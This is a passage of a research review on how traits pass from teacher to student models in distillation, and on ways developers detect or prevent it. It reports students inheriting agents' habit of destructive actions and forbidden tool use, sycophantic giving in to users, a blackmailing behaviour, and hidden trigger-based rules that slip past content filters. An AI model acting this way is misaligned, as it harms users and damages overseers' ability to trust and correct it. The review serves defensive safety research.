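To measure the trait, Tang and Yen used ManagerBench, a set of scenarios in which a model runs an operation and must choose between two options. In one, a delivery company can halve its delivery times if it accepts a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is how often the model chooses the safe option when people could be hurt, and control pragmatism is how often it pursues its goal when only property is at risk. A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100% for harm avoidance and 0% for control pragmatism.

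The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting copy in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding copy in 56.3%. Their scores on tests of knowledge hardly differed. Tang and Yen altered a second teacher, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, in the same way. These are the students' harm avoidance scores, in percent, with the gap between the students of the two altered teachers in the last column:

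| Teacher and student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen to Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen to Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen to Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral to Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 | 13.5 |
| Mistral to Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
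| Mistral to Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

With the Qwen teachers, all three students followed the expected order. Tang and Yen repeated the training twice for two of the students, using different random seeds. The gaps in these repeat runs were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite. For both students, the gap in the table is the largest of the three runs. The average gap over the three runs is 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 points for Granite.

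Two of the students, Ministral and Granite, avoided harm more often after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers than before, but less often than after training on the original model's answers. A developer who only compared these students before and after training would have seen an improvement.

One drawback of Granite's greater caution was that it also became more reluctant to risk property. Its control pragmatism fell from 94.7% to 81.7% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers.

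The Mistral teachers had much less influence, and the cause is unclear. They differed from each other in harm avoidance almost as much as the Qwen teachers did (26.8 points versus 31.4). A close relationship between teacher and student doesn't explain the pattern either. Ministral comes from the same company as the Mistral teachers, but it showed a smaller gap than Qwen2.5-7B.

### Harmful requests and forbidden tools

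Tang and Yen also used HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. The students' scores didn't consistently follow their teachers' attitudes to harm. This is only weak evidence that refusals don't transfer, because the altered teachers hardly differed on these tests. On HarmBench, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5% of requests and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rose from 12.5% to between 20% and 22% whichever Qwen teacher it learned from, which may reflect a general loss of safety training.

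Another test, PropensityBench, puts an agent under pressure by making its permitted tool fail repeatedly while a forbidden one is available. When the forbidden tool had an obviously harmful name, Qwen2.5-7B used it in 11.4% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 4.4% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. Most of this difference arose because the first student used any tool in 37% of scenarios and the second in only 17%. For Granite, the rates of forbidden tool use were 74.6% and 67.9%, but that gap nearly disappears under most kinds of pressure if unfinished attempts count as failures. The evidence that the trait extends to tool use is therefore weaker than the ManagerBench results.

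### What in the answers carried the trait?

Tang and Yen first looked at divergence tokens, which made up about 2% of the text. Many were common words, punctuation or formatting, and the 40 most frequent for each teacher included no words about harm or safety. Whether a word was a divergence token also depended on its context. For example, 35% of the uses of "how" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers were divergence tokens, compared with none in the harm-avoiding teacher's answers.

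They then trained new students with the divergence tokens left out of the loss, and others with the same number of random positions left out. These are the gaps in harm avoidance, in points:

| Positions left out | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Excluding the divergence tokens removed 28% of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Granite, compared with excluding tokens at random. Only the Granite result clearly exceeds the variation between training runs. The remaining gap for Qwen2.5-7B, 19.6 points, is within the 18.7 to 27.7 range that different seeds produced without any exclusion.

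Some of the trait may have survived because the researchers' definition of divergence tokens misses some differences between the teachers. A position counts only if the teachers' most likely tokens differ. Suppose one teacher gives "therefore" a 90% probability and the other gives it 60%. Their most likely token is the same, so the position doesn't count, but the second teacher will produce another token four times as often. A student could learn this difference from many completions.

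The divergence tokens also suggest that the teachers' special training left visible traces. Tang and Yen list the ten words whose divergence rates differed most between the teachers. Eight of these words, or close forms of them, appear in the sentence endings that the researchers used to alter the corresponding teacher. They include "spread", "round" and "how" for the harm-accepting teacher, and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding one. The 22 training sentences seem to have affected the wording of thousands of science answers. A teacher that picked up its attitude to risk in ordinary training might not leave such traces.

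In another experiment, each of the three untrained student models paraphrased the teachers' answers before the students trained on them. A gap remained in all nine combinations of paraphraser and student. For the Granite student, it was 22.2 points when Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the answers, 14.7 when Ministral did and 7.3 when untrained Granite did.

The rewriting was fairly light, so it doesn't rule out wording as the cause. In Qwen2.5-7B's versions, more than 90% of the words from divergence positions were still present, and about two-thirds of them were divergence tokens again. The rewriters also had their own effects on the students. Training on text that Ministral rewrote lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance by 10 to 27 points, whichever teacher wrote the original. Ministral was the least harm-avoidant of the three untrained students.

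### Can later training close the gap?

Tang and Yen tried to correct the students after distillation, using 5,000 prompts from a public safety dataset. They either fine-tuned the students on the safer of two answers to each prompt or used both answers as preference data for DPO. Harm avoidance changed as follows, in percent:

| Student and its teacher | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
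| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.6 | 3.1 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting | 31.0 | 3.5 | 39.3 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, original | 44.7 | 7.6 | 72.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, harm-accepting | 28.1 | 4.1 | 65.5 |

DPO made every student more cautious, but the students of the harm-accepting teacher still scored lower than those of the original model. The difference shrank from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. DPO on scenarios written to resemble ManagerBench didn't eliminate the difference either. After DPO, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student was still far more cautious than any Granite student had been before DPO.

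SFT on the answers labelled as safer made the students less safe. They chose the harmful option in over 90% of scenarios and complied with far more harmful requests. The reason is unclear.

Diluting the teacher's text during distillation worked better. When half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers were replaced with the original model's, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance was no longer distinguishable from that of a student trained only on the original model's answers. For Granite, three-quarters of the answers had to be replaced.

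### Agents that delete things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether an agent's habit of deleting things could pass to student models through plans for harmless work. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response, then had it write 400 short plans for tasks such as listing directories and preparing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "wipe" or "clean". Each student trained on the remaining plans, then chose an action for each of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

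Students based on the same Llama model chose a destructive action in 35.5% of trials, up from 1.2% before training. For the only student from another family, Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5% across three runs (35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%). In the 3.6% run, the model chose the destructive action less often than before training.

Some of the increase probably doesn't come from the teacher's habit. Llama students of a control teacher trained on random harmless tasks chose destructive actions in 16.4% of trials. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the short plans, which train a student to commit to an action immediately. They didn't train a Qwen control student, and the Qwen student's rate rose by 9.3 points, less than the 15.2-point rise that the control training caused in Llama.

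The evidence is stronger for students built on the same model as their teacher. In a longer test, agents could investigate before acting, and the environment carried out their actions. The Llama students of the biased teacher destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 5.4% and 11.2% for two kinds of control student. This test didn't include the Qwen student. In a test of file permissions, the Qwen student picked up its teacher's preference for one command, using it first in 45% of cases compared with none before training, but that test had only 20 tasks.

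A classifier that only counted words could still perfectly separate the filtered plans from the untrained model's. The biased teacher's plans averaged 9 to 14 words and about one tool call, while the untrained model's averaged 65 words and 3.5 tool calls. Brevity alone doesn't explain the habit, because the control teachers wrote in the same style and their students became far less destructive in the longer test.

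The filter may also have passed on information about the teacher's habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, but no more than three of the 400 from either control teacher. In the worst case, plans survived for only 22 of the 60 prompts. The mix of surviving prompts therefore reflected the habit, even though each remaining plan looked harmless. Transfer didn't require this selection, since the habit also passed between copies of larger models whose plans mostly survived the filter. Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what carried the habit.

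### Sampled text and token probabilities

Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation, with Qwen2.5-7B and Granite answering the 6,943 science questions themselves. For each token $y_t$ that the student wrote, they compared its probability under the student and under the teacher:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is positive when the student gives the token a higher probability than the teacher does. Training reduces the average, which makes the student less likely to write text to which the teacher gives a low probability. Granite and Qwen split text into different tokens, so for Granite the researchers compared the smallest stretches of text that begin and end at a token boundary in both systems.

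Both student models again scored higher on harm avoidance when their teacher was harm-avoiding. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. Granite scored 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are less than half the average gaps from training on the teachers' text. The two methods aren't directly comparable, though, because the on-policy runs used a much lower learning rate.

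*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* makes a closer comparison between text and probabilities, although its teachers and students all belong to the same family, either Qwen or Gemma. The most effective trigger for the teachers' hidden refusal rule consisted of the common words "name", "difference" and "many", scattered through the prompt. For 3,000 ordinary questions, students learned either from the teacher's sampled answers or from its token probabilities on those answers. They then refused this share of prompts containing the trigger:

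| Student | Before training | Sampled text | Token probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Sampled text did pass on a more general trait in the same study. The researchers trained a teacher on practice questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and then had it answer the 3,000 ordinary questions. Training on these answers raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on the test from 50.0% to 57.3%. Training on answers from a teacher that had not been trained on the practice questions lowered the score slightly, to 49.2%.

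Unlike the refusal rule, test practice can affect almost any answer. An attitude to harm is also general, which may be why it was passed on through Tang and Yen's science answers. In the agent experiments, a teacher that learned to destroy things only after a trigger phrase did not pass on this habit at all, but it had also learned the habit less thoroughly than the other teachers had learned theirs.

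Most of these results come from a single training run per student. They suggest that training only on sampled text lowers the risk from rare conditional rules but not from general tendencies.

### How hidden is the signal?

The proof about shared starting parameters doesn't cover students from another family, so their change in behaviour needs a different explanation. A teacher that has learned to weigh risks differently might also explain its steps or compare alternatives differently, even in a physics problem. A student from any family could learn this way of reasoning from thousands of examples. Number lists can show little of this reasoning, which would explain why they seldom transfer behaviour between families.

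If this is right, the signal may be hard to notice without being truly hidden. To find out, researchers could test whether people or other models can tell the two teachers' science answers apart. They could then rewrite the answers much more thoroughly, so that both sets match in style and in the structure of their reasoning, and see whether the students still differ. If they do, that would be much stronger evidence of a hidden signal.

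It is also unclear how often this happens with unaltered teachers. Training on the original Qwen3-32B's answers moved all three students towards that model's harm avoidance score of 50.6%. But the original Mistral teacher scored 36.8%, and training on its answers moved Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral further from that score. The students had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. The blackmailing behaviour that passed from Gemma to Nemotron is better evidence that a trait nobody planted in the teacher can pass between model families.

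## What can developers do to detect or prevent inheritance?

Developers can test the teacher model before it generates data, screen its completions, change how the student model trains on them and test the student afterwards. Deleting suspicious examples works when a few examples cause the trait, but not when many examples across the dataset each contribute a little. Most other measures work only if the developer already knows which trait to look for. A method from October 2026 doesn't require this, but the evidence for it so far comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and preferences for animals.

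### Testing the teacher

Developers can detect a trait with the least effort before the teacher model generates any data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how well teachers' behaviour predicts a student's. They studied one form of sycophancy, in which a model answers a factual question correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. They tested each model on 1,000 questions with 11 different objections, ranging from a mild "Are you sure?" to a claim that the textbook gives a different answer.

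The researchers then trained 15 students with DPO. In each dataset, one teacher wrote every preferred completion and another wrote every rejected one. DPO moves the student towards whatever distinguishes the preferred text from the rejected text, so their predictor was the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving in, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$. It explained 76% of the variation among the students.

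Nearly half of Olmo 3's preference data pairs a preferred completion from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. A student trained on these pairs gave in 35% of the time, up from 12% after SFT. Swapping the labels, so that the smaller model's completions were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

This test uses 11,000 short exchanges per teacher, which take little compute to generate compared with a full dataset. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) proposes an even smaller check. A developer collects a model's answers to 20–40 prompts that invite a trait, has a judge score them, and treats the trait as natural to the model if the average score is at least 70. A full study of how the model responds to steering towards one trait takes about 13 GPU-hours, and the short check requires generating roughly a thirtieth as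 much text.

Neither check can detect a trait that nobody thought to test. A teacher's score also only roughly predicts its student's, as in Google DeepMind's blackmail tests. The sycophancy experiments used pairs of teachers from the same model family and students with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Developers who can access a teacher's internals may also be able to weaken a trait while it generates text. *A balloon effect* (2026) identified the components that introduce a hidden trait into a teacher's text and altered their activations during generation. This cut transfer by 46–52% compared with altering a random set of the same size, but the study carried only one pair and one type of data through to training.

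### Screening the data

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. To find one, a developer collects activations while a model has instructions to show the trait, and again while it has instructions to avoid it. Subtracting the averages gives

$$d=\frac{\bar a_{+}-\bar a_{-}}{\|\bar a_{+}-\bar a_{-}\|}$$

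*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses five system prompts for a trait and five against it, and pairs each prompt with 30 questions, which gives 150 activations per side.

To screen a dataset, the developer runs each record through the student before training, averages the activations over the completion, and takes the inner product with $d$. This is the record's projection onto the trait. A useful comparison is with the student's own completions $\hat y_i$ to the same prompts:

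$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\cdot d$$

If the teacher's completions average 1.4 on the sycophancy direction and the student's own average 0.9, training on the teacher's data will probably make the student more sycophantic, even if no single record looks bad. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that the Anthropic study found strong correlations between the data's projections and the changes in behaviour after fine-tuning. Computing the projections requires no training run, but generating the student's own completions takes extra compute, and the developer needs a separate vector for every trait.

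*From Data to Behavior* (2026) averages the untrained student's activations over the whole dataset, adds that average to the student's activations while it answers test questions, and checks whether unwanted behaviour appears. This method doesn't need a vector for each trait, but the developer still has to choose test questions that would bring the behaviour out.

For preference data, a developer can also start by comparing the preferred and rejected completions. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject or style. They grouped related features and calculated which groups were more active in the preferred completions. On Olmo 3's preference data, these differences explained 90% of the variation in how the groups changed after DPO.

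The same analysis found pairs that reward a model for complying with unsafe requests, and the student did score lower on safety after DPO than after SFT. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, explaining 58% of the variation. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the student much.

### When does deleting examples work?

Xiao and Aranguri traced a bad behaviour that nobody had planted back to the preference pairs that caused it. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, refused harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

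For each pair in the training data, the researchers subtracted the average activations of the rejected completion from those of the preferred one. This difference gives the direction in which the pair should push the student. They also calculated the differences between harmful and harmless completions to 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, and averaged them to get a single probe. They flagged the pairs whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to the probe as suspected causes of the behaviour. Many of these pairs were mislabelled, with a harmful completion marked as better than a refusal.

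The researchers then changed 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs and repeated the DPO training:

| Change to the preference data | Harmful completions |
|---|---:|
| None | 7.63% |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.67% |
| 30,000 pairs removed, ranked by a model judge | 3.61% |
| 30,000 pairs removed, ranked by the probe | 2.86% |
| Labels swapped on the probe's 30,000 pairs | 1.66% |

Removing the pairs the probe chose cut the behaviour by 63% and left maths and instruction-following scores intact. Swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%, but the school maths score fell from 72.5% to about 68%. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, the judge's ranking worked better than the probe's. With the judge's ranking, 3.48% of completions were still harmful, compared with 5.13% with the probe's.

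Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking the whole dataset costs about $30 with the probe and $500 with the judge. Those estimates exclude the search for the 150 prompts. For each of 8,000 candidate prompts, they generated 100 completions with the extra instruction and 100 without it from each of two versions of the model, for a total of 3.2 million completions. The probe also requires a student that has already learned the behaviour, so the developer has to pay for training twice.

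Blank, Ying and colleagues tried the same method on Olmo 3's sycophancy. They removed up to 60,000 of roughly 260,000 pairs, and the student gave in to objections about as often as before. They didn't measure flattery, which is a different form of sycophancy.

The reason seems to be that no small set of examples in the data causes the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one exchange, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrects a fact. None of those shows a model abandoning a right answer. Preferred completions agreed with users no more often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one of two completions endorsed a user's false claim, it was the preferred one in just 10.6% of cases.

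A bad probe could have produced the same failure, so the researchers tried another way to find influential pairs. They measured how much a system prompt describing sycophancy raised the probability of each preferred completion relative to the rejected one, then trained a student on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs. With Olmo 3's usual settings, this student was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. The method did work on an older preference dataset, which suggests that Olmo 3's data has few influential pairs to find.

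Training on random samples of different sizes supports this, since about 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect. Removing 60,000 pairs leaves around 200,000, far more than the student needs to learn the trait. In OLMo 2, by contrast, the pairs on the probe's list made up under 8% of the data but accounted for most of the behaviour.

If a trait is spread this widely, the developer has to change where the text comes from. Blank, Ying and colleagues suggest choosing preferred and rejected teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or having a judge pick completions from a large pool of models. Training only on the part of Olmo 3's data made with such a pool produced less than half the increase in sycophancy. For SFT data, replacing completions with another teacher's has also worked where deletion failed.

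Both attribution experiments used preference data, and the results may differ for SFT. When the researchers used SFT on the preferred completions alone, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with DPO. Similar attempts to find and remove the SFT records behind Olmo 3's everyday habits mostly worked no better than removing records at random.

Traits that someone has deliberately planted in a teacher have also survived defences applied only to the data.

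### Naming the trait during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the completions. The developer adds a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, trains the student on these records, and removes the system prompt afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the student answered in Spanish and in capitals. When the training records began with "You always speak in Spanish", the student later answered in English, often still in capitals.

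The SFT loss suggests why. Training raises a token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the student already gives that token. If a student answering an English question gives the first Spanish word a 2% probability, $1-p$ is 0.98. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised that probability to 95%, $1-p$ is only 0.05, so training does little to make the student speak Spanish without the instruction.

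Tan and colleagues also tried the method on data that makes models behave badly in general. One dataset contained insecure code, another examples of cheating on tasks, and a third only unpopular tastes in art and music. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training records greatly reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions, and the students still learned the narrow task. The researchers claim only early signs of success for subliminal learning.

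The prompt has to describe the trait. An otherwise similar prompt that didn't mention insecure code had no effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper of the same name by Wichers and colleagues, found that prompts that brought out a trait more strongly before training also tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. Developers can therefore compare prompts before training, but the method may work poorly if a base model ignores the instruction or a well-behaved assistant refuses it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for bad advice often failed to produce any, and proposes using small sets of added parameters instead of the prompt.

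A more serious side effect is that the student may keep the trait but show it only in some contexts. Tan and colleagues could bring back harmful behaviour with a system prompt about code security that they hadn't used in training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured the problem in a variant that trains a model to associate bad behaviour with an invented word. The misalignment score was 0.21 on familiar test prompts without any cue. It rose to 0.38 when the system prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.51 for a quarantine. Telling the model that it was not in such an environment often had the same effect as telling it that it was.

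*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to bring a trait back when they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. Similar wording was a weaker predictor. Developers therefore can't rule out that the trait will return by testing only prompts worded like the training prompts. The study covered two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, and its evidence is correlational.

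*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the trigger by adding the inoculation prompt only to records that contain the trait. Clean records get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions not to show the trait. The developer has to separate the records first, which is hard if the trait is spread across all of them.

### Limiting how far the student moves

A developer who doesn't know the trait can restrain the student's changes in general. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty for moving away from the original model's token probabilities. In simplified form, the loss is

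$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{0}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the student before training. The weight $\lambda(t)$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes over the data and then falls steadily to zero.

One study tested a training penalty on five assistants of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using data from copies of the same models that favoured a particular animal. With number lists, ordinary training raised the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and the penalty reduced this rise to 0.2. With maths reasoning, the penalty reduced the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9. The students' average gain in maths accuracy hardly changed (22.2 points against 23.0), although Llama had a loss of 7.3 points. Rewording the prompts, freezing some layers and stopping training early were all less reliable.

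A test with a more visible trait shows why timing matters. GPT-4.1 nano wrote maths solutions in French, and the student then answered English questions:

| Training of the student | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Penalty that fades after the first pass | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
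| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |

The figures for French are averages over the whole training run, so part of the 39.1% comes from before the late penalty began. Even so, the late penalty reduced maths accuracy far more than the early ones did.

The method needs an extra pass through the original model at each step. It also limits all changes, including wanted ones. All the students in these experiments were already assistants, whereas a base model has to change a lot to become one. Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably pass on misalignment in their models, so they don't know whether the penalty would prevent it.

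Bhalla and colleagues compared several countermeasures on the same traits. They planted habits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and talk of goblins in 5% of the prompts in Olmo 3's SFT and preference data, then intervened during DPO. Subtracting a trait score from the reward, inoculation, and steering the student towards the trait during training all reduced the habits fairly consistently. Leaving out individual tokens worked less well for broad habits such as cheerfulness, but was among the best countermeasures for formatting habits such as bold text and em dashes.

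### Auditing the student

Testing a student model only at the end of training may miss a trait that appeared earlier. Yanagisawa and colleagues saw students' animal preferences spike and then reverse, so they measured these preferences throughout training. Preferences also shifted when the teacher had no favourite animal, especially for animals the student already preferred, so an audit also needs a control student trained on data from a teacher without the trait.

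Developers can track trait directions during training to catch inheritance early. Blank and colleagues found that students shifted steadily towards the teacher's steering vector over the first 1,000 steps, while control students' similarity to it stayed near 0.1. *Trait-space Monitoring* recalculates the student's position on several trait directions at every saved checkpoint. Both approaches depend on having the right directions to track.

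Xiao and Aranguri found OLMo 2's harmful compliance without specifying in advance which behaviour to look for. They compared how the model responded to real users' prompts before and after DPO, and grouped prompts and training pairs with similar changes in activations. Some groups reflected harmless habits, such as bold titles and longer replies to "Hi". Others contained harmful requests and the mislabelled pairs behind the model's compliance. People still had to read the groups and decide which mattered, and a trait spread across all the data might not form a group.

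In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for inherited traits in the student's parameters. One teacher generates $m$ datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same student on each, changing copy $j$'s parameters by $\Delta_j$. If all the teacher's datasets transmit its trait, each $\Delta_j$ should contain about the same amount of that trait, while the skills learned will vary by task.

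The average change $\bar\Delta$ contains both the trait and the skills, and the skills may be larger. The researchers therefore also calculate how much the changes vary:

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^\top,\qquad \hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides each component by its variance. Suppose the trait component averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a skill averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The trait's weight becomes $1/0.01=100$ and the skill's becomes $3/2.25\approx1.3$, so the skill almost disappears from the estimate even though it was three times as large as the trait. The researchers prove that $\hat u$ points close to the trait if the trait is much more consistent than any skill and the trait's strength doesn't rise and fall with the skills.

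They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using teachers that favoured particular animals and ten kinds of task, including number lists, names, minerals, code and news summaries. For each test they calculated $\hat u$ from nine tasks and applied it to a student trained on the tenth. Subtracting some or all of that student's change along $\hat u$ removed the animal preference with almost no loss of skill. Subtracting five to eight times as much made the model mention the animal even when answering questions such as the capital of France, so an investigator can see what the direction represents. The theory doesn't fully explain this result, since pushing a model that far the other way might be expected to suppress mentions of the animal.

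It is unclear how far the method scales. The matrix calculation takes little compute because it has only one dimension per dataset, but the developer has to fine-tune a student on every dataset. The experiments used small LoRA adapters, one model and one kind of trait, and the same system prompt gave the teacher its trait in every task. A backdoor that appears only in some contexts would violate the method's assumption that the trait is consistent.

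The method also returns a direction even when there is no harmful trait to find. In a real project, the most consistent trait a teacher model passes on might be its tone or its frequent use of bullet points. Real teachers have many such habits, and a single direction could mix them together. Egan and colleagues therefore describe the result as a lead for people to inspect. They haven't tested the method on students from a different model family than the teacher.

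### Keeping records of who wrote and judged the data

A developer who finds a trait in a student model needs to know which models it could have come from. Each training record can include the teacher's name and exact version, its system prompt, any model that rewrote the text, and the judge and its score. These fields are easy to record when the data is generated but may be impossible to reconstruct later.

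Xiao and Aranguri provide the most direct evidence that such records help. Twenty models had written OLMo 2's preference data, and some wrote far more than their share of the suspicious completions. Removing everything written by the four worst models cut harmful compliance by 69% when the probe chose the models, and by 85% when a variant of the probe chose them. This didn't lower the school maths score, but it probably discarded many more than 30,000 pairs, so it doesn't prove that removing all of a model's data is more precise than removing individual pairs.

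Developers can also apply the teacher test to mixed data if they record which model wrote each completion. If model $i$ wrote $n_i$ preferred completions and gives in to objections at a rate of $\sigma_i$, the average rate for the preferred completions is $\sum_i n_i\sigma_i/\sum_i n_i$. Blank, Ying and colleagues calculated this for Olmo 3 but couldn't for Tülu 3, another set of models from the Allen Institute, because its preference data doesn't include the name of the model that wrote each completion.

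A developer who knows which model judged the training data can avoid evaluating the student with that model or a closely related one. Records of the models used can't remove an inherited trait, though, and they usually go back only as far as the immediate teacher.

The table below shows the measures researchers have tried against each route by which students inherit traits. "Untested" means none of these studies reports a result for that combination. The successes come from different models and traits, so their sizes aren't comparable.

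| Route of inheritance | Testing the teacher | Deleting records or tokens | Replacing completions or labels | Inoculation | Early penalty on change | Searching for unknown traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few faulty examples | Untested | Mostly worked | Mostly worked | Reduced planted habits | Untested | Found one behaviour |
| A visible style in every completion | Untested | Untested | Untested | Worked | Worked | Untested |
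| Preference pairs from two unlike teachers | Predicted the student's rate | Failed | Worked | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Ordinary SFT completions on many subjects | Rough guide | Mostly failed | Mostly worked | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Unrelated text, same starting model | Partly predicted transfer | Content filters failed, masking divergence tokens worked | Untested | Early signs of success | Reduced animal preferences | Found animal preferences |
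| Useful tasks, different model families | Rough guide | Partly worked | Partly worked | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| The teacher's token probabilities | Untested | Partly worked | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
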